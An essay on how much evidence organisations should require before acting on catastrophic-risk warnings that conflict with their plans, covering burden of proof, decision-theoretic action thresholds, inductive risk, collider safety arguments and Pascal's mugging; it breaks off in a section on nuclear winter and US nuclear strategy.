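# Standards of proof for catastrophic-risk claims that conflict with institutional plans

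## What a standard of proof is when a plan is at stake

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before someone acts on a claim. Courts have the most elaborate set of such standards, but any organisation that runs something dangerous applies one, whether or not it is written down. The choice of standard matters when a claim conflicts with a plan already under way. An agency or company may have spent money, announced dates and staked its leaders' reputations on a course of action when an engineer or outside scientist warns that it could end in disaster. Such a warning is a *catastrophic-risk hypothesis*, a claim that a course of action could cause very large and perhaps irreversible harm. When the evidence is strong enough to take seriously but doesn't settle the question, someone still has to decide what to do, often before better evidence can arrive.

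On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. Two days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still allowing the model to fly. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data to warrant it (Insurance Journal, *U.S. FAA Reaffirms Safety of Boeing 737 Max as Groundings Continue*, 2019). The European Aviation Safety Agency, which usually followed the FAA, moved to ban flights that same day but said it was "too early to draw any conclusions" about the cause. These statements suggest that the two regulators disagreed more about what to do until the cause was known than about the evidence they had.

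### Standard, burden and default

The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. The *burden of proof* determines which side must supply it, and therefore which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *default* is what the organisation does if neither side meets the standard. For the FAA on 12 March, the burden was on whoever wanted the aircraft grounded, and the default was to keep it flying. After a second crash, the European regulator's default was to stop flights.

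Two well-known statements of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a threat does not excuse inaction, show that the standard of proof and the burden of proof can change independently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes both. The 1992 Rio Declaration concerns the standard. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further and places the burden on the proponent of an activity. *Precautionary Principles* rejects critics' reading that a reversed burden requires proponents to prove safety with certainty, which they say would halt nearly everything. Proponents have to show safety up to some threshold, which someone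 still has to set.

The table shows the two possible burdens of proof applied to the same middling evidence, a 10% chance of disaster, with the standard set at 95% in both rows.

| Rule | Who bears the burden | What they must show | What the evidence supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if shown dangerous | Critics of the plan | At least a 95% chance of disaster | 10% | The plan goes ahead |
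| Proceed only if shown safe | Those who run the plan | At least a 95% chance of no disaster | 90% | The plan stops |

In each row, the side with the burden of proof fails to meet it, so the default applies. With a 95% standard, this happens whenever the chance of disaster is between 5% and 95%, a range that covers most serious disputes. Suppose instead that each side need only show that its claim is more likely than not. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the critics still fail but the planners now succeed, so the plan goes ahead whichever side has the burden. Reversing the burden therefore gives little protection against unlikely disasters unless the standard for safety is also strict. For some industries, even 95% would be far too lax. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory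 Commission's requirement that reactor designers show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years.

The 10% in the table is a plausible figure for disputes about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments would adopt cost-effective mitigations, the experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe were above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24. These estimates are judgements that can't be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes, which is typical of the evidence a decision-maker gets.

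Neither rule specifies which claim the evidence has to support. If a rocket has failed on 100 of its 1,000 flights, nobody can prove that the next flight will fail, but the claim that it has roughly a 10% chance of failing is about as well supported as an engineering claim can be. A manager who asks for proof that the flight will fail and an engineer who offers proof of the 10% risk are arguing about different claims, though both may think they are arguing about the strength of the evidence.

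Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. Proponents have a reason to investigate an activity if they must show that it is safe, but they may prefer not to look if it counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Arcuri, who would have the two sides share the burden, with critics bringing some evidence of serious harm and proponents bringing information about the activity. But if both sides fall short, sharing the burden does not settle what the organisation should do, and it will follow its existing timetable unless someone has chosen a default beforehand.

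The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how badly the burden of proof can be misplaced. Foam struck the orbiter during launch, and a team of engineers asked for images of the possible damage while the crew was still in orbit. Shuttle managers refused. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the refusal left the engineers having to prove the flight was in danger without the images that could have proved it. The Board believed that people who run high-risk operations should have to prove them safe, and wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof."

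Placing the burden on the planners has its own difficulty. Safety is usually harder to show than danger, because one failure can establish a danger but no run of successes quite rules it out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an AI developer who claims a capability only has to display it, but one who claims safety needs evidence that hazardous behaviour will stay absent under conditions the tests did not include. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would still apply the strict rule to its project, so a team could not pass the next checkpoint without a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The proposal concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.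 If so, the rule amounts to a ban until the science improves. The permissive rule fails in a similar way when the only conclusive evidence of danger would be the disaster itself.

### Misses and false alarms

A decision-maker who is unsure whether a danger is real can err by failing to act when it is (a *miss*) or by acting when it is not (a *false alarm*). With the same evidence, a higher standard of proof for acting on warnings means fewer false alarms but more misses, so reducing both requires better evidence.

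If the starting assumption is that no danger exists, statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. Researchers ordinarily guard harder against type I errors, because accepting a false claim can distort later work, while overlooking a true one for a while does less damage. That reasoning applies to science as a search for truth, but a regulator who wrongly believes a substance is safe may cause deaths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several authors who conclude that regulators should therefore prefer the false alarm. Toxicologists already do so routinely when they take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for humans. They use this factor as a default until they have better information, not because they believe humans are 100 times as sensitive.

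A participant at a National Academies workshop on science and the courts made a related complaint about judges who throw out epidemiological studies because they miss the 0.05 level of statistical significance. Disciplines choose significance levels to suit their own aims, and a court or a launch director may have different aims. A result that is not statistically significant has missed a particular threshold, which does not show that the danger is absent or that the threshold suits the decision.

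Misses are also easier to recognise than false alarms. A catastrophic miss is unmistakable, though people recognise it late. A false alarm immediately takes money and time from the people who held the plan. But when an organisation heeds a warning and nothing happens, observers often cannot tell whether the warning was false or the response prevented a disaster. This makes it hard to learn from experience whether the standard of proof was too low.

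### The legal ladder

American law provides a scale for comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out this scale, starting with the "hunch", which falls below the lowest standard and justifies no police intrusion. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed the standards as percentages.

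| Standard | Typical use | Rough meaning | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping or frisking a person | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing | 42.1% |
| Probable cause | Arrest, search warrant | A fair probability | 49.7% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | More likely than not | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights, some fraud claims | Highly probable | 73.4% |
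| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | Firmly convinced | 90.1% |

The lower figures are uncertain. The judges' answers on reasonable suspicion had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, compared with 7.0 for reasonable doubt, and an earlier survey of federal judges put reasonable suspicion at 30.9%. Still, a 10% chance falls below every average in the table. If those averages are taken literally, evidence of that strength would not entitle a police officer to pat someone down. Yet hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, so the ladder cannot be a general guide to when evidence is strong enough to act on.

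The highest legal standards of proof are high for reasons peculiar to courts. Chief Justice Burger (1979), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas*, explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. Two private litigants in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal case, society takes on almost all the risk because it regards convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes Kaplan's version of this reasoning, in which the threshold depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If missing a real danger could kill thousands and a false alarm would delay the plan by a season, the same reasoning gives a threshold far below 50%. The threshold rises again if stopping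 the plan could also do great harm, as with a vaccination campaign.

*Addington* concerned a prediction. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous to himself and others. His lawyers asked for the criminal standard. Burger replied that reasonable doubt suits criminal trials because they deal with "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused did the act. He doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. The Court chose the middle standard, partly because doctors and relatives would keep watching the patient and could get a mistaken confinement reversed. Warnings of catastrophe are also predictions, so an organisation that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will in practice reject them. The Court's reasoning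 about reversal applies too, because managers can usually restart a paused plan, at some loss, but cannot undo a catastrophe.

A launch schedule also has no equivalent of an innocent defendant's right not to be punished, though the people who depend on the schedule have interests that count. And an organisation that weighs a warning about its own plan lacks a judge's independence, because it is a party to the case. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety official at NASA's Johnson Space Center whose job included giving an independent assessment of his own activities.

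That last difference is a reason to fix the standard before hearing the evidence, as courts do. Philosophers of law disagree about whether the standard in criminal trials should vary with the stakes, and one objection is that this would treat defendants unequally. An organisation that sets its standard after a warning arrives has a cruder problem, because it can always demand slightly more evidence than the warning contains. It can do the same if the standard is set in advance but worded vaguely. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reviews two experiments with students in mock criminal trials, in which changing the verbal definition of the standard did not alter verdicts. When one of the two research teams stated the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, higher figures produced more acquittals. Other studies have found that wording has some effect, so the case for numbers is only suggestive.

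### Four responses to a warning

A court generally chooses between two outcomes, such as conviction and acquittal. An organisation that receives a warning has at least four options. It can reject the warning and carry on. It can study the matter further. It can keep the plan but reduce the risk with a partial measure, such as an extra inspection or a lower operating limit. Or it can change the plan by delaying, redesigning or abandoning it.

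An organisation need not apply one standard to all four. The police need less evidence for a frisk than for an arrest because a frisk is less intrusive, and the Congressional Research Service describes a general pattern in which less intrusive actions require less proof. Randall's version of the precautionary principle, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly links the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the threat and the potency of the remedy. Randall adds that a remedy should require less evidence if it is likely to produce new evidence. By that test the case for photographing Columbia's wing was very strong, but the managers treated a request for study as if it were a request to change the plan.

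An organisation's plan may continue while it investigates a warning. If so, the organisation has for the time being made the same choice as one that rejects the warning, and if the danger is near, the outcome may be the same. If it suspends the plan while it investigates, it accepts a real loss on unproved evidence. The FAA did each in turn with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 12 March 2019 it was reviewing data with the aircraft still in service. The next day it grounded them, and its *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data.

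Boeing (2019) recommended suspending the whole fleet of 371 aircraft while declaring that it still had "full confidence" in their safety. Whether prudence, public relations or both motivated the statement, it was coherent, because a decision-maker can act on a warning without believing it if wrongly ignoring it would do enough harm. Much wasted argument in these disputes comes from confusing whether to act on a warning with whether it is true.

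Several kinds of evidence show how decision-makers settle such questions, but none is enough by itself. Decision theory gives a threshold for action based on the harm from a miss and from a false alarm, but someone has to supply estimates of those harms and of the probabilities. Case histories, such as the record of the Challenger launch in 1986, show where real organisations placed the burden of proof and what followed. But historians tend to choose cases because of how they ended, so the cases can't show how often warnings prove right. Experiments can isolate one influence, such as whether people scrutinise unwelcome evidence more harshly, but they usually use volunteers whose careers don't depend on the answer. Written rules record what an organisation has promised to do, which may differ from what it does under pressure. The decisions that AI developers recorded in 2025 and 2026 are the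 most directly relevant evidence, but most of the accounts come from the developers themselves, and nobody can observe what would have happened had they chosen otherwise.

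## How much evidence a change of plan should need, in theory

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Under its basic rule, an organisation that has received a warning compares the expected loss from changing its plan with the expected loss from carrying on. The *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which changing the plan has the lower expected loss.

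### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the plan goes ahead unchanged, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let C be the cost of acting, including any benefits that a delay gives up, and e the share of the risk that acting removes. An organisation that carries on has an expected loss of pL. One that acts pays C for certain and keeps part of the risk, so its expected loss is C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than epL, or equivalently when

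p > C / (eL).

In an invented example, a company could spend $0.5 billion on a product redesign that would halve the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe. With costs in billions of dollars, the threshold probability is 0.5 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

At exactly 0.1%, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, but redesigning breaks even on average. If 1,000 companies faced this decision and all of them redesigned, they would spend $500 billion in total. For 999 of them, no catastrophe would have happened anyway, so their spending would gain them nothing. The remaining company was heading for a $1 trillion loss, and the redesign gives it a 50% chance of avoiding that loss, which is worth $500 billion.

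Suppose that before the warning, a well-informed person would have put the probability at 1 in 10,000. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The company starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 and has to reach 1 to 999, so it needs a ratio of about 10. A positive result has a ratio of 10 if the test detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 9% of harmless cases.

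| Probability the organisation requires | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the action threshold) | About 10 |
| 10% | About 1,100 |
| 50% | About 10,000 |
| 95% | About 190,000 |

A company that insists on 95% certainty needs six independent findings, each as strong as the one that already justified the redesign. It is hard to see how it could get them for a catastrophe that has never happened.

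The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It would rise to 10% if the redesign cost $50 billion, and to 5% if the redesign cost $0.5 billion but removed only a hundredth of the risk. Cheap partial measures can have much lower thresholds. An inspection that costs $5 million and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 20,000, so this company should have ordered it before anyone gave a warning. When several measures pass their thresholds, the best is the one with the largest net gain, epL − C.

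The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 1 in a million would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to justify the redesign. Two people can therefore agree about the costs, the harm and the strength of the new evidence, and still disagree about what to do.

One objection is that nobody has a well-supported value of p for a catastrophe without precedent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger with the risk from AI, replies that Challenger's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert estimates. When doing nothing is one of the options, the choice can't wait for better evidence. This is a good answer to someone who treats ignorance as a reason to carry on, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

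Uncertainty about p can also favor a change of plan. Suppose the company doesn't know whether the probability is 0.01% or 1%. If it gives the two figures equal weight, the average is about 0.5%, five times the threshold. The 1% figure accounts for nearly all of that average, so a company that can't rule it out has a reason to act.

### When waiting is worth it

Managers who don't want to choose between acting and carrying on usually propose further study. The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the most a company should pay for one. Suppose a study would detect a real danger 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If the probability of danger is 1 in 10,000, the company should not redesign without the study, because it would spend $500 million for an expected benefit of $50 million. A positive result would raise the probability to about 0.9%, well above the threshold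 for redesigning. Redesigning only after a positive result has an expected net benefit of about $40 million, so the company should pay no more than that for the study.

A weaker study might be worth nothing. If its most alarming possible result had a likelihood ratio of 5, that result would raise the probability to only 0.05%, so the company would continue with its plan whatever the study found. It helps to ask beforehand which finding would change the decision, because if nobody can name one, running the study amounts to continuing with the plan.

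Now suppose the probability is already 0.2%, so the company would gain by redesigning at once. Waiting for the study may still be better, as the table shows. The table leaves out the price of the study and assumes that the redesign would work equally well later.

| Choice at a probability of 0.2% | Expected gain over carrying on |
|---|---|
| Redesign now | $500 million |
| Study first, if the harm cannot arrive before the result | About $894 million |
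| Study first, if a real danger has an even chance of striking before the result | About $445 million |
| Stop the plan during the study, at a cost of $50 million | About $844 million |

Study does well in the second row because it preserves nine-tenths of the benefit, and the company pays for the redesign in only about 1.2% of cases. That advantage disappears if a real danger has more than about a 44% chance of striking before the study ends. If that chance exceeds about 6%, halting the plan during the study is better than letting it run. Further study is therefore worthwhile only if its result could change the decision and would arrive before the harm. A temporary halt can meet the second condition with little loss. If the organisation cannot halt the plan and better evidence may come too late, it faces what writers on AI policy call the evidence dilemma.

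### Whether experts can leave the values to others

The formula suggests a division of labour in which scientists and engineers estimate p, and managers or the public decide how bad the losses are. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether experts can estimate p without making value judgements. The dispute is about *inductive risk*, which covers both the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the harm that error would do.

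Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

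Rudner also considered the reply that a scientist should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that acceptance involves values. Richard Jeffrey renewed the reply in 1956. He argued that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all, and scientists do better to supply probabilities. A defender of Jeffrey can also dispute Rudner's answer, since being 10% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a further hypothesis about that 10%.

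Jeffrey's advice is more useful to anyone who has to compare p with an action threshold. Suppose a scientist with a 95% standard announces that there is no good evidence the product is dangerous. The managers need to know whether the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. They have learned almost nothing about that from the announcement, but may take it to mean that the probability is lower. By applying the 95% standard, the scientist has made the managers' decision for them with the wrong threshold.

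But even a reported probability depends on earlier choices. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists already run inductive risks when they choose methods and classify data, before they have a probability to report. One of her examples was research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks either missing a tumour or reporting one that isn't there. An older view allowed values to influence which ideas scientists pursue but not how they test them. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces how philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s had already found that values could not be kept wholly out of testing.

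Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. Part of her case concerns the format in which they have to report. For example, an adviser might think a probability is between 0.05% and 0.5% but have to report it as either "negligible" or "significant". Both options misstate her belief, so she has to consider which misstatement would do more damage.

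The practical remedy is for the pathologists to report the tumour count under both classifications, so that a manager can see whether p crosses the threshold under either. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, because those they made unconsciously would escape scientific control.

### Three in a million

Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had needed to be that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow. Six years later, a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck seemed to answer this question. She reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had led one of the project's laboratories. In her account, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, J. Robert Oppenheimer had told Compton that the heat of a bomb might fuse hydrogen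 in the oceans or nitrogen in the air and burn up the Earth. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance above about three in a million, but the result was slightly lower and work continued.

In the formula, e is 1 because giving up the bomb would have removed all of this risk. A threshold of three in a million would therefore imply that Compton thought the loss of the Earth about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. With about 2.3 billion people alive, the limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. But Buck also quoted Compton as preferring Nazi slavery to running "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, rules out accepting any risk at all.

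Probably no one ever calculated such a figure. The only source is Buck's paraphrase, published 14 years after the first test. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's figure in 1975. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Soon after the war, though, he had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine.

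Calculations in a 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists supported Bethe. The report found that heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that the scientists called the ratio of energy loss to energy production a "safety factor", and that it shrank at high temperatures. They still thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. A physicist can conclude from a calculation that an event is impossible and consistently think that someone should check the calculation.

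### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this second thought a precise form. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

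The experts have estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that they made a mistake. Even a proof of impossibility, such as Bethe's, sets only P(X | A) to zero.

Suppose the report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000. The reader thinks that even if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is just over that, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw in the argument.

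When a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any correction will raise it, because the true risk can be only slightly smaller. For the same reason, the adjustment hardly matters to larger risks. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

The guess of one in 1,000 for the rate of serious flaws can be compared with an estimate from biomedicine. A statistical model implied that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. The rate of serious flaws could be higher than this, because retraction catches only the flaws that people notice, but it could be lower in physics, because biomedicine may be more prone to error. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which nobody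 yet knew about, and his estimate of the planet's age was far too low. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected one reaction of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

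The paper's main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis used an argument with around 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

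The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. It had relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But anyone able to make that observation lives on a planet that survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. This bound was lower than the earlier one, so the flaw had not concealed a danger. Still, the episode shows that able physicists had relied on a faulty argument when the whole planet was at stake.

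The smaller an official risk estimate is, the more the chance that it is wrong outweighs it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind that figure is flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is at least 10⁻¹⁸. That is still tiny, but it is 10²² times larger than Mangano's bound.

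Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable loss. If the Geneva collider destroyed the Earth, at least 6.5 billion people would die. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance that the safety argument is seriously flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no basis for such confidence and conclude that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

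The weak point is P(X | ¬A), which nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and someone who thinks the threat has no plausible mechanism can reasonably make this term very small. The paper is more convincing about the remedy, which is to add independent arguments. The main analysis of black holes at the Geneva collider combined three, all of which would have to fail before the disaster became possible. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced detectable effects. If they lost their charge too, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

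### Whether precaution blocks every option

The precautionary principle favours caution, as do low thresholds and doubts about safety arguments. The Rio Declaration's version, which concerns only cost-effective measures, is compatible with the action threshold. The best-known attack on stronger versions is *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003). Sunstein takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that such a rule gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A regulator who blocks a nuclear plant for fear of an accident may keep a coal plant running, and its smoke also kills people. If any possible harm is enough to forbid an option, the rule forbids building the nuclear plant, blocking it and any compromise between the two.

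Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appeals to people because they apply it to some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than new technology, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. He observed that Europe had been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

He thinks the weak versions of precaution are sensible, so his criticism is narrower than critics of precaution sometimes suggest. He says that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. Like Randall, he would match the response to the strength of the evidence, starting with research and moving to public disclosure and then controls as the evidence gets stronger.

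Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about the burden of proof. He argues that the rule makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. That is an advantage, but the rule avoids paralysis only if it applies to a definite class of activities, such as selling new chemicals, and not to every choice a government makes, including the choice to regulate.

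An organisation that uses an action threshold avoids the paralysis by counting the risks of acting as well as the risks of carrying on. Suppose the redesign in the earlier example would itself create a 0.1% chance of a different $1 trillion disaster. That adds $1 billion to the expected cost of acting and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the company can still use the threshold to decide. It might find the result hard to trust if the new risk were as poorly understood as the old one. Sunstein's objection still largely applies in such cases, because each option avoids one of the risks and caution alone can't decide between them.

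The trouble is worst when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Some theorists then recommend *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare uses it to argue for precautionary regulation of AI, on the ground that waiting until costs and benefits can be measured is worse when there is a meaningful risk of catastrophe. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes the rule as tempting for AI and similar problems but warns of serious difficulties if removing the worst case would create other high risks or give up very large benefits.

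Maximin also has the odd result, in the worked example, that the company should keep its original plan. The redesign halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss but doesn't rule it out, so the worst case with the redesign is the same loss plus the cost of the redesign. Because maximin ignores probabilities, making a catastrophe less likely has no value under the rule, even though that is all most safety measures do.

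### Pascal's mugging

Another objection applies even if the arithmetic is correct. A threshold of C / (eL) falls towards zero as L grows, so anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave it in 2007.

In Bostrom's (2009) story *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger without a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 days, compared with the one he would give up. He hands over the wallet because he sets no limit on the value of days of life and doesn't discount for risk.

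The mugger's method is uncomfortably similar to the argument about flawed safety reports. He reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible" to get him to admit that the probability isn't zero. Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil because no one can prove it harmless. Their main reply was that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses cancel. Pascal could likewise reply that some other stranger might reward him hugely for keeping his wallet. This reply fails against a warning about a particular plan if the warning gives a reason to think that catastrophe is more likely with the plan than without it.

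Cancellation requires a rough symmetry, which a clever mugger can remove. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a pub and doesn't claim to have magical powers. He appeals to plausible claims about how many people may live in the long-term future and to the minute chance that an ordinary act could affect them.

Other replies change how people handle tiny probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson proposed penalising claims that a person is unusually well placed to affect a vast number of others, by giving them a lower starting probability the more people are at stake. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this might penalise such claims even when they were probable enough to act on. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of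 expected value, and the two examine how far that would protect him from later muggings.

An organisation could also ignore every probability below some fixed level, as Compton reputedly did. This rule is easy to administer and lets the organisation dismiss the mugger, but small risks add up. If the cut-off is one in a million, and a programme involves 10,000 separate operations that each carry a nine in ten million chance of catastrophe, the organisation will ignore the risk from every operation even though the programme as a whole has nearly a 1% chance of ending in disaster.

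How much this matters depends on the probability at issue. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. Those claims could be mistaken, but an organisation that doubts a claim of 10% is in an ordinary dispute about evidence. The threshold for the company in the worked example is 1 in 1,000, and no mugger could make his claim nearly that probable by raising his offer. The paradox becomes serious only when the possible loss is so large that the threshold falls below any probability people know how to estimate.

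## Nuclear winter and United States nuclear strategy

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill much of the Earth and ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part. In 1983 it became a warning about the United States' decades-old strategy of deterring a Soviet attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Few people in the dispute thought the chance of a severe effect was tiny, so the puzzles about tiny probabilities hardly arise. The government had no agreed figure for that chance, and it kept its strategy.

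### From burning cities to failed harvests

The nuclear winter hypothesis depends on a chain of events. Nuclear explosions would start fires in cities and forests, which would produce soot, the black part of smoke that strongly absorbs sunlight. Hot air would carry the soot upwards. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but particles can stay for years in the stratosphere, which lies above the weather. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, it would darken and cool the ground, and crops would fail.

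In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke that fires in a nuclear war would produce. A Swedish journal had asked Crutzen for an article on damage to the ozone layer, and the two men extended the work to fires. In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first rough estimates of the smoke's effect on climate in *Science*, in a paper known as TTAPS after the initials of their surnames. According to *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023), the government scientists responsible for understanding the effects of nuclear weapons had been completely unaware of the phenomenon until then.

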